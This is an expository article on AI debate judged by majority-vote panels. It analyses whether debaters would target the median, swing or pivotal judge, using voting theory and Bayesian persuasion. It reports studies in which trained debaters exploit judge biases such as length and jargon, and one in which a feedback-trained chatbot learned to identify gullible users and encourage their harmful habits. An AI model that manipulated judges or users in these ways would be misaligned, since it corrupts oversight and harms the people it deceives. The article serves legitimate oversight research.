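# Targeting the median or swing judge when AI debates are decided by majority vote

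## Debate before a panel of judges and the idea of a pivotal judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the method with one human judge in mind, though they also suggested that several judges might vote. If a panel of five decides by majority, three votes win and a fourth adds nothing, so a debater who can tell the judges apart has a reason to work harder on some than on others. The terms "median voter" and "swing voter" come from economists and political scientists, who have long studied elections with a similar structure.

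### How debate works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could be told that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

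The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the debaters, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees one line of argument rather than the full list of considerations for either place, and each debater has steered that argument towards the point where they think the other is weakest.

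The method assumes that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honest argument wins. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and their own evidence was modest. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and used it as the judge. An honest debater and a lying one, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. But neither debater could misstate a pixel, so the experiment left out most of what makes it hard to keep persuasion honest.

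They also offer an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle questions in the class NP when a single system gives it evidence. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. A majority vote of five quick checks is itself a quick check, so the formal result favours neither a single judge nor a panel. The difference between them lies in how real judges err and how debaters can exploit those errors.

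Under the original rules, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Most experimenters instead assign one right answer and one wrong one, to see whether the honest side wins. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer hard questions about short stories that only the experts had read. They gave the consultant the correct answer half the time and let the judge ask questions. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when people played the experts, but the researchers found no difference when GPT-4 did.

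Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on scientific topics that few lay people know. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. Under consultancy they went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compares debate with consultancy, using disputed factual claims. The comparison matters for targeting because a consultant can flatter a judge's prejudices with no opponent to point it out. Any experiment in which one AI system writes persuasive messages and no opponent replies has the same form as consultancy, so its results may overstate what those messages would achieve in a debate.

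### Why use more than one judge

When a debate is about a short story, researchers have an answer key and can count how often the judge sided with the correct debater. Questions of value have no answer key, and questions of strategy often have none that anyone can consult before the decision is due. One of the sample questions in the 2018 proposal, whether to interview a job applicant, is of this kind. Irving and colleagues concede that one can believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

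*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later essay on the human side of debate, goes further and argues that people and cultures will keep disagreeing about which actions are good even after long reflection has removed their errors. It then considers only one individual's values, describing that case as hard enough. A verdict on a contested question of value requires going beyond that case, since a lone judge would apply only his or her own values, and the usual remedy is a panel that votes.

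Most researchers who propose panels do so for a different reason, to reduce error. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists among its open questions whether to pool several people's ratings, weight them by confidence, or let the raters talk first. The agenda assumes throughout that a right answer exists and that someone could in theory know it. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used a single judge each time. They tested panels of three to seven, partly because a diverse jury might be harder to exploit than one person with predictable blind spots.

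Researchers can catch a debater who wins by targeting one judge's weak spot if the question has an answer key, because the verdict will be wrong. Without an answer key, the majority's verdict is the only standard, so they can't distinguish a verdict won this way from any other.

### The median voter theorem

The economist Duncan Black published the median voter theorem in 1948, for committees that vote on motions. Suppose the options lie along a single scale and each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the member has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. If the number of members is odd, the median member's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

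Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, lists the school-leaving age as a natural fit for single-peaked preferences. If five members must set it and their favourites are 14, 15, 16, 18 and 19, then 16 wins a majority vote against any other age. Against 18, it gets the votes of the members who favour 14, 15 and 16. Against 15, it gets the votes of those who favour 16, 18 and 19. The median member and the two members on the side away from the rival always make three votes. If the last member's favourite moved from 19 to 25, the average would rise by more than a year, but 16 would still win.

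Congleton (2002), in *The Median Voter Model*, distinguishes a strong form of the theorem, that the median voter gets her favourite option, from a weak form, that she always votes for the option that wins. A five-member committee choosing between 15 and 18 illustrates the weak form. Two members prefer 15, two prefer 18, and the median member, whose favourite is 16, casts the deciding vote.

Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no winner. In Congleton's example, Al ranks three policies III, II, I; Bob ranks them I, III, II; and Cathy ranks them II, I, III. A majority prefers III to II, another prefers II to I, and a third prefers I to III, so every policy loses to one of the others. When the options differ in more than one respect, such as cost and location, a median voter exists only if tastes are spread very symmetrically. For that case, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved a weaker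 result in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. They showed that, under certain conditions, nothing can beat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote.

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, extended the idea from motions to parties. He put voters on a scale from 0 to 100 and started two parties at 25 and 75. If most voters stand near the middle, both parties move towards 50, since each gains more votes there than it loses when voters at its own extreme stay home. If voters cluster at the two ends, the parties move apart. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*, concludes from the later literature that we should generally expect two parties not to converge, despite the pressure to do so. Even in electoral theory, then, the advice to target the median depends on conditions such as how voters are distributed.

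### Moving a position and moving a judge

In Downs's model, a party wins over the median voter by moving its position to hers. A debater assigned to defend Alaska can't change its answer, so it can only try to change the judge's opinion. The median voter theorem treats opinions as fixed, so it can't be used to predict how easily the median judge will change her mind, and she may be the most stubborn of the five.

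Downs discusses persuasion in a separate part of the article. Some voters lack the facts to know which party would serve them better, and persuaders can sway them with true but one-sided facts. This is much closer to what a debater does, and the voters open to it are the uncertain ones, wherever they stand on the scale.

Under the original rules of debate, where debaters choose their answers, both mechanisms are available. A debater could adopt the answer that the median judge already likes, and if both did so, they would end up on the same side, as Downs's parties do. That would be pandering, but it would take no skill at persuasion. Debaters can't do this when experimenters assign the answers.

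### Median, pivotal, swing and most persuadable judges

A judge's leaning is the probability, before any targeted argument is heard, that the judge will vote for a given debater. The median judge is the one in the middle when the panel is ordered by leaning.

A pivotal judge is one whose vote decides the verdict, given how the others vote. Congleton credits the idea to Condorcet (1785). On a panel of five, a judge is pivotal when the other four split two against two. Each of the three judges in the majority is therefore pivotal in a 3–2 verdict, but no judge is pivotal in a 4–1 verdict. Before the vote, a judge has only a pivot probability, which is the chance that the other four will split evenly.

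A swing judge is one whose vote is uncertain, with a leaning *p* (the probability of voting for the debater) near one half. The most persuadable judge is the one for whom a given argument produces the largest push, or change in the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Measuring persuasion in log-odds accounts for how little room near-certain judges have to move. A push of 0.9 raises a leaning of 0.50 to 0.71, but a leaning of 0.98 only to 0.99.

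One judge often fits several of these descriptions. On an invented panel that divides into two camps, with leanings of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, the judge at 0.50 is both the median and the swing judge. If the judges vote independently, that judge's pivot probability is 75%, and nobody else's reaches 50%. The debater is comfortably ahead on the next panel, which is also invented.

| Judge | Leaning | Push from the same argument | Pivot probability | Description |
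|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.2 | 15% | Swing judge |
| B | 0.70 | 0.9 | 19% | Most persuadable judge |
| C | 0.75 | 0.2 | 21% | Median judge |
| D | 0.80 | 0.2 | 23% | None of the four |
| E | 0.98 | 0.1 | 27% | Likeliest to be pivotal |

Judge E's vote decides the verdict only when the other four judges split evenly, which is fairly likely because those four include every judge whose vote is in real doubt. But E already votes for the debater 98 times in 100, so the debater would waste its effort on E. The case for targeting the pivotal judge therefore has to consider both how likely a judge's vote is to decide the verdict and whether that judge can still be persuaded to change their vote.

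When there are only two possible answers, the theorem's conditions always hold, because two options fit on a line, no cycle can arise, and the judges can be ordered from least to most favourable to one of the answers. But this order can change from one question to the next. The judge in the middle on whether to close a factory may be at one end on whether to make a vaccine compulsory. Legislators are more consistent, since Congleton cites a finding by Poole and Daniels that a single dimension explains 80 to 90% of recorded votes in the US Congress. A debater facing a panel that consistent could learn the order once and reuse it, but with a less consistent panel it would have to work out the order for each question.

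There are three views on how a debater should approach such a panel. One is to concentrate on the pivotal judge. Another is to assemble the winning coalition (any set of judges large enough to carry the verdict) that takes the least effort to persuade. Sceptics, citing the record of election campaigns, expect targeting to add few percentage points to what the best general argument, the one that works best on average over all the judges, would achieve. The views differ on whether a debater can tell in advance which judge is pivotal, whether an argument tailored to that judge beats the best general one, whether the opposing debater cancels the gain, and how much the voting rule and the make-up of the panel change the target.

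## The case for persuading the pivotal judge

The argument for persuading the pivotal judge is that a debater should use its few words where they are most likely to change the verdict. In Carro and colleagues' panel debates, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Every judge on a panel reads the same transcript, so in a debate about whether to close a factory, a sentence about lost jobs, meant for a judge who worries about jobs, takes the place of one that might have persuaded another judge.

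### From one vote to the verdict

Suppose that the panel has an odd number of judges and that they vote independently. Take any one of them and call her leaning *p*. The debater can win the verdict in two ways. The other judges may already supply a majority, in which case her vote changes nothing, or they may split evenly and she may then vote for the debater. If *A* is the probability that the others supply a majority by themselves, and *d* is her pivot probability, the debater's chance of winning is

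*V* = *A* + *d* × *p*

Neither *A* nor *d* depends on her own leaning, so an argument that raises *p* and leaves everyone else unmoved raises *V* by exactly *d* times as much. If *d* is 0.5, taking her from 0.4 to 0.6 adds ten percentage points to the debater's chance of winning. (Under another voting rule, *d* would be the probability that the others fall exactly one vote short.)

Lionel Penrose used pivot probability to measure a citizen's power in an election. As *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) explains, he assumed that everyone else votes at random. On that assumption, each judge on a panel of three has a pivot probability of 0.5, regardless of the judges' views on the question. A debater may know more about the panel than this assumption reflects. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) extends the measure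 to cases where some combinations of votes are more likely than others. In those cases, judges with equal votes can differ a good deal in how often they decide the outcome.

A small push *t* on a judge's log-odds raises the leaning by about *t* × *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25*t* for a judge at 0.5 and 0.09*t* for one at 0.9. Multiplying by the pivot probability gives the debater's gain per unit of push on that judge:

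*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) rated debaters' persuasiveness with the Elo system from chess. In that system the log-odds of winning are proportional to the difference in ratings, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a push of about 0.58 in log-odds. But the ratings average over many questions and don't show whether one argument would move two different judges equally.

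Presidential candidates in the United States face much the same calculation, with states in place of judges. Strömberg, in *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, worked out how a candidate should divide resources to have the best chance of a majority in the Electoral College. More should go to states that are likely to be decisive and that also have very close elections, the two factors in the formula above. Candidates seem to follow this reasoning. Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, found a correlation of 0.9 between the visits that are optimal in his model and the visits candidates made, in both 2000 and 2004. The correlation is not evidence that the visits changed any votes.

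### A panel with one undecided judge

In a hypothetical panel of three, a supporter has a leaning of 0.9 toward the debater, an undecided judge 0.5 and an opponent 0.1. The debater starts with an even chance of winning.

| Leaning | Pivot probability | *p*(1 − *p*) | Gain per unit of push | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 69% |
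| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 15% |

The middle judge's vote decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which has a probability of 0.82. Usually the supporter votes for the debater and the opponent votes against (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), but occasionally both do the reverse (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Each outer judge's vote is decisive only half the time, because the middle judge is equally likely to vote either way. The middle judge is therefore the most likely to decide the outcome and the easiest to move, and about 69% of the gain from pushing all three judges equally would come from her.

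On these figures, a push on either outer judge is worth 22% of the same push on the middle one. Politicians seem to favor swing voters less strongly than this. In a study of American trade policy, the economists Ma and McLaren estimate that the political process gives a voter in a non-swing state 77% as much weight as a voter in a swing state. The comparison is loose, since a non-swing state still contains many undecided voters and governments have aims other than re-election.

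An undecided judge isn't always the best target. If a second opponent replaces the supporter, the leanings become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The undecided judge then decides the outcome only when the two opponents disagree, which happens 18% of the time. The gain per unit of push on her falls to 0.045, the same as for each opponent. The debater now needs at least one opponent's vote to win. This calculation takes the available arguments as given, and the best target may differ in models where the persuader can design what the voters learn.

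### How much harder a targeted argument must push

The alternative to targeting is a general argument that pushes all three judges equally. On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, the general argument gains 0.045 + 0.205 + 0.045 = 0.295 per unit of push, while an argument that moves only the middle judge gains 0.205. To match that gain of 0.295, the targeted argument must push her 0.295 ÷ 0.205 = 1.44 times as hard as the general argument does.

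That figure applies when the targeted argument has no effect on the outer judges. If it keeps half of the general argument's effect on them, the factor drops to 1.22. If it puts them off as strongly as the general argument would win them over, the factor rises to 1.88.

The factor depends heavily on the panel. The best single target in the table below is the judge with the largest gain per unit of push.

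| Leanings | Best single target | Pivot probability | Share of the total | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | the judge at 0.5 | 0.98 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | the judge at 0.5 | 0.82 | 69% | 1.44 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | the judge at 0.5 | 0.75 | 59% | 1.69 |
| three at 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 33% | 3 |
| four at 0.9, one at 0.5, four at 0.1 | the judge at 0.5 | 0.52 | 32% | 3.2 |
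| 0.98, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 | the judge at 0.70 | 0.19 | 26% | 3.9 |
| five at 0.5 | any | 0.375 | 20% | 5 |
| nine at 0.5 | any | 0.27 | 11% | 9 |

Targeting looks best when a small panel has two firm camps and one judge between them. If three judges have probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 of voting for the debater, the outer two are nearly immovable, so a general argument gains almost nothing over one aimed at the middle judge. When all the judges are alike, a targeted argument must move its judge n times as far as a general argument moves each of the n judges to do equally well. Targeting also has little advantage on the five-judge panel where the debater is comfortably ahead (0.98 down to 0.55), because a given amount of persuasion raises the chance of winning by almost the same amount for four of the judges.

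When each judge is equally likely to vote either way, pivot probability falls from 0.5 on a panel of three to 0.375 on a panel of five and 0.27 on a panel of nine. On the panel of nine, the other eight judges split four against four in 70 of 256 possible sets of votes. For larger bodies, pivot probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of voters. The decline is slower when the panel is firmly divided. With four firm supporters, four firm opponents and one undecided judge, the undecided judge still decides the outcome 52% of the time. But a general argument gains more from eight outer judges than from two, so the break-even factor is 3.2 on that panel, compared with 1.44 on a panel of three divided just as firmly.

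How much this matters in percentage points depends on how large a push real arguments give. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) roughly measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one AI debate over who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. Judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. For a judge who starts at 0.5, a shift of 8.6 points is a push of about 0.35. This figure is probably high for rewriting of this kind, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

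On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, a general argument with a push of 0.35 raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60.2%. An argument that pushes the middle judge just as hard and the others not at all raises it to 57.1%. If that argument pushes her twice as hard, the chance rises to 63.8%, which is 3.6 points higher than with the general argument. At the two ends of the confidence interval, this advantage is between one and five points. In the most favourable case for targeting, the argument pushes the middle judge twice as hard and still moves the other two as much as the general one does, which raises the chance to 66.8%, an advantage of 6.6 points.

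If each of nine judges has a 0.5 chance of voting for the debater, a push of 0.35 on all of them raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70.5%. The same push on a single judge raises it by only 2.4 points.

Stronger arguments make it harder for targeting one judge to beat a general push, even on the divided 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel. There, a general push of 2, enough to move an undecided judge from 0.5 to 0.88, gives the debater a 92.7% chance of winning. Making the middle judge certain to vote for the debater gives only 91%, since the debater still loses if both outer judges vote against it. So targeting is most likely to beat a general push when arguments are fairly weak and the outer judges are hard to move.

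### How training could produce targeting without intent

A debater might come to favour the pivotal judge without anyone, including the debater, planning it. In Irving and colleagues' original game, each debater maximises its probability of winning, which on a panel is *V*. The rest of the argument is a derivation from that objective, not an observed result.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many arguments, and the training algorithm makes those that earned an above-average reward more likely in future. Suppose the reward is 1 if the majority votes for the debater and 0 if it doesn't. An argument that turns a 2–1 defeat into a 2–1 victory raises the reward from 0 to 1. One that turns a 2–1 victory into a unanimous one earns nothing extra, and neither does one that turns a unanimous defeat into a narrow one. Over many debates, moving a judge therefore pays off in proportion to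 how often her vote decides. For small pushes the expected reward changes by

Σ *d* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (push on that judge)

where the sum runs over the panel. These are the same gains as in the table for the three-judge panel, so 69% of the credit for a uniform push goes to its effect on the middle judge. The training algorithm needs no concept of a median or a pivotal judge for this to happen.

If the reward is the share of votes, the pivot probability no longer matters, and each judge counts in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, the middle judge's share of the credit falls from 69% to 58%, and the break-even factor rises from 1.44 to 1.72. The change is modest because this reward still gives more credit for judges who are easy to move. On the panel with two opponents (0.5, 0.1 and 0.1), the undecided judge gets 58% of the credit when the reward is the share of votes but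 only a third when it is the majority verdict. So a per-vote reward also encourages a debater to pursue swing judges, sometimes more strongly than a majority reward does.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a per-vote reward of this kind in a large debate-training experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in one role and to criticise the solutions in another. They sampled a weaker judge model eight times on each debate and gave each side a reward equal to its share of the votes, so a side with six of the eight votes received 0.75. They did this to smooth the reward, since a majority rule would have given the winner the same reward for 6–2 as for 8–0. But all eight votes came from one judge model reading the same transcript, so the debaters had no differences between judges to exploit.

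The reward formula affects which judge a debater gains most from persuading. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded debaters with a single judge's confidence in their answer, and also tried the logarithm and log-odds of that confidence. If a designer averaged the log-odds over a panel, an equal shift in any judge's log-odds would earn the same reward, so the formula would no longer favor persuading the undecided judge. Averaging the logarithm would make the same shift most valuable on the judge most opposed to the debater's answer. In the single-judge experiment, debaters trained on the alternatives won 42% and 41% of the time against those trained on plain confidence, so removing the preference for the undecided judge might slightly reduce debaters' persuasive skill.

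A debater can learn to tailor its arguments to a judge only if it receives some clue about who is judging. If the experimenters draw each panel at random and tell the debater nothing about it, the debater can learn at most one general style, weighted towards the sort of judge who is often pivotal. If the same people judge repeatedly, or if judges ask questions during the debate, the debater could use their habits or questions as clues.

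In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed similar targeting outside debate. They trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, and a small minority would rate it well for encouraging the habit. The background text hinted that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned from the reward alone to recognise them and encourage the habit, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. But the chatbot had no opponent and each user's rating counted separately, so the model learned to find the most persuadable people, who need not be pivotal.

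In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, despite facing an opponent, because the judge model favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that trained debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. That makes it more plausible that debaters trained before a varied panel would learn to exploit whichever differences between judges help them win. It doesn't show that they would settle on the pivotal judge, since exploiting a bias that every judge shares would work better.

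A debater could also target the swing judge without being trained to do so. Khan and colleagues had a debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. If the second model instead predicted how each panel member would vote and picked the version most likely to win a majority, it would also give more weight to judges whose votes were more likely to be decisive.

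### Assumptions behind the calculation

The figures above assume that the judges vote independently. If they don't, the debater can't calculate a pivot probability by multiplying the judges' separate leanings. Suppose three judges each vote for the debater half the time overall. In half the debates, all three find the debater's case strong, and each votes for it with probability 0.9. In the other half, all three find it weak, and each votes for it with probability 0.1. Each judge's pivot probability is then 0.18 instead of 0.5.

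AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether answers are correct, tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from five strong judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Three judges as good as that one would have reached about 97% by majority vote if their errors had been independent. A panel of similar models will therefore rarely be divided, so a single judge's vote will rarely decide the outcome.

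Dependence also makes the pivotal judge harder to recognise. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) distinguishes a voter's influence, the chance of being pivotal, from the voter's effect on the outcome. A judge who always votes for the expected winner can have a large effect without ever being pivotal, and a debater that studied past verdicts might mistake that judge for the one to persuade. An observer with no vote can also have a large effect by convincing the committee. If the judges talk before they vote, the best target may be a judge who is good at persuading the others, which the formula doesn't account for.

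A debater also needs to know the judges' leanings, or at least which judge is in the middle. If it picked one of the three judges on the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel at random, the break-even factor would rise from 1.44 to 3. If it found the middle judge 70% of the time and otherwise chose an outer one, the factor would be 1.88. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior belief but didn't disclose it to the debaters, so their panels don't directly test targeting. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models could choose which side to defend. They were much more likely to abandon their usual side when told about a judge who favoured the other one. So models do act on a leaning they are told about, at least by changing sides. Experiments on how well models predict people's opinions from limited information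 address whether they can infer a leaning themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the same argument pushes every judge equally in the same direction. Carro and colleagues found an exception when they instructed AI judges to start from either a correct or a mistaken view of the topic. In panels of three copies of one model, reading the debate raised the share of right answers from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges who started from the correct view and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those who started from the mistaken one. In log-odds, the two groups moved by similar amounts (about 1.2 and 1.1) in opposite directions. If judges on one panel differed in this way, a general argument would win some votes and lose others. That would make targeting easier to justify, provided that the undecided judge still responds to argument.

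It is less clear whether undecided people are easier to persuade. In the same study, human judges with low confidence before the debate improved by about four points more than confident ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 69% share understates the middle judge's importance if undecided judges respond more strongly in log-odds, but overstates it if they are undecided because they follow the arguments less closely. Experiments that measure how the same message affects different kinds of people provide direct evidence on this question.

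The break-even factor of 1.44 also holds only if the other judges don't mind an argument aimed at someone else. They read it too, and the opposing debater can point out what it leaves out or whom it flatters. The opponent can also make the same calculation. On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, a unit of push on the middle judge is worth 0.205 to either side, so two capable debaters would compete for her vote, and the one better able to tailor its argument would have the advantage.

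## The case for assembling a winning coalition instead

When no judge is in the middle, winning one judge's vote helps little unless the debater also wins another. Suppose three judges each have a 10% chance of voting for the debater, who then wins 2.8% of the time. The debater can add a total of 4.4 to the judges' log-odds, divided however it likes. If it puts it all on one judge, that judge's chance of voting for it rises to 90%, but it still wins only 17% of the time because it needs a second vote. Dividing the total equally among all three judges gives 25%, and dividing it equally between two gives 30%, the best of these options. These two can be any of the three judges, so the debater can choose the pair that is easiest to persuade on the facts of each question.

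Economists have developed a theory of persuading groups that vote, and in much of it the persuader targets a winning coalition rather than a particular voter.

### Persuading one rational listener

The theory builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender influences a listener by choosing what the listener can learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

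The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then sees an incriminating result 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict.

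The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still does best to act on its results. Her belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, so it averages 30%, the same as before the investigation. The prosecutor can't raise that average. He can only get as many convictions from it as possible, by making her just sure enough of guilt to convict in some cases and certain of innocence in the rest.

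### Three voters and a coalition that changes

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, applied this idea to a politician who wants a group to approve a proposal by majority vote. Their main example has three voters and three equally likely states, or possible facts about the proposal. The proposal could be a clinic that a city will build in one of three districts, with one voter living in each. Everyone pays for the clinic, but only the voter who lives near it benefits by more than they pay. If the voters reject the proposal, each gets a payoff of zero.

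| Voter | Payoff if the site is *a* | Payoff if the site is *b* | Payoff if the site is *c* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 | −0.3 |

Without further information, all three vote no. If the politician reveals the site, two of the three vote no. The politician can instead announce one district where the clinic will *not* go, choosing at random between the two true announcements. If the announcement is "not *c*", the site is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. Voters A and B each expect (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 from approval, so they vote yes and outvote C. Similarly, A and C vote yes after "not *b*", and B and C vote yes after "not *a*", so the proposal always passes.

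Each voter is in the majority two times out of three, with an expected gain of 0.05, and is left out one time in three, with a loss of 1, so the average is a loss of 0.3. All three would have been better off if the politician had told them nothing, even though each yes vote was sensible when cast.

The politician gains a good deal from being able to change coalitions. If A and B had to supply the majority every time, each would need to believe that the clinic had at least a 1 in 2.1 chance of going to his district. The politician could then win approval at most 70% of the time, which is 30 percentage points less than when the coalition can vary.

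No voter in this example is the median in any useful sense. The three are equally opposed at the start, and the announcement determines which of them ends up opposed when the group votes. A debater who had studied this panel's past votes could not have singled out one judge to persuade, because each judge had joined the majority two-thirds of the time.

### Voters who would agree if they knew the facts

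In the clinic example, the voters disagree even when they know everything, so it represents a dispute about values fairly well but a question with a right answer poorly. Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can end up worse off even when all the voters would vote the same way if they knew the true state and agree on which states are better than others. They use a diagram to show this, but an example with invented numbers can show it too.

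Suppose a proposal turns out well in 14 cases out of 30, fails mildly in 10 and fails severely in 6. Every voter wants to approve it only if it will turn out well, and values approving it in that case at +1. Voters differ in how much they mind the failures. The politician can issue either of two honest reports. Report 1 rules out a mild failure, and the politician issues it in 9 of the good cases and all 6 severe ones. Report 2 rules out a severe failure, and the politician issues it in the other 5 good cases and all 10 mild ones.

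| Voter | Mild failure | Severe failure | Expected payoff after report 1 | Expected payoff after report 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | −1.4 | +0.04 | −0.53 | −0.25 |
| B | −0.4 | −4 | −1.00 | +0.07 | −0.47 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.44 | +0.13 | +0.29 |

With no report, A and B vote no and the proposal fails. After report 1, A and C approve it, and after report 2, B and C approve it, so it always passes. It is a bad proposal in 16 of the 30 cases, and two of the three voters are worse off on average. If the politician had to win over A and C every time, the proposal could pass at most 82% of the time. With B and C, the limit would be 88%, so switching between coalitions raises the pass rate by 12 percentage points over the better fixed coalition.

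The median voter does matter in this example, but that voter is A after report 1 and B after report 2. On this view, a persuader still has to win the median voter's vote, but can partly choose which voter is the median.

Alonso and Câmara break the politician's best strategy into two steps. The politician first gives the whole group good news about the proposal, as far as the facts allow, and then adds a detail that pleases some voters and displeases others, in such a way that a majority is always pleased. They prove that under simple majority rule this strategy never leaves a majority better off than no information would. If it did, the politician could make the information a little vaguer, win approval more often and still keep enough votes. A majority is strictly worse off whenever the best strategy has to use more than one coalition. (They also find that voters may prefer a supermajority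 rule, because it forces the politician to tell them more.)

### Private messages

So far every voter has heard the same announcement. In *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), the sender can also write to each voter separately. The voters all want to approve a good proposal and reject a bad one, but some need more convincing. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and three voters will approve it if they are at least 60%, 75% and 80% sure it is good.

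With a public message, any evidence that convinces the 75% voter also convinces the 60% voter. The sender therefore aims at the 75% voter, who is the median, and gets all the good proposals and a third of the bad ones through, or 66.7% of the total. But this makes the 60% voter surer than she needs to be, which doesn't help the sender.

Private messages let the sender use that surplus elsewhere. With these thresholds, the formulas of Chan and colleagues give the following plan, in which the sender privately tells either two voters or nobody to approve.

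| Voters whom the sender tells to approve | If the proposal is good | If the proposal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 64% of the time | 33% of the time |
| 75% and 80% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% and 80% | 0% | 9% |
| Nobody | 0% | 58% |

A voter who receives a yes message doesn't know who else has received one. The 80% voter, for example, gets one in 36% of the good cases and 9% of the bad ones, so she is exactly 80% sure that the proposal is good. The proposal now passes 71.2% of the time, 4.5 points more than with the best public message. If the voters compared messages, the plan would fail, because the 60% and 80% voters would realise that the sender pairs them only when the proposal is bad. As Chan and colleagues point out, private persuasion has no advantage over public persuasion once voters can freely share what they heard.

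The published article, *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), changes the set-up so that voters personally lose something by voting for the sender's action, and some lose more than others. Private messages again raise the chance that the action is adopted, but they can't make adoption certain if no voter, deciding alone, would adopt the action without persuasion.

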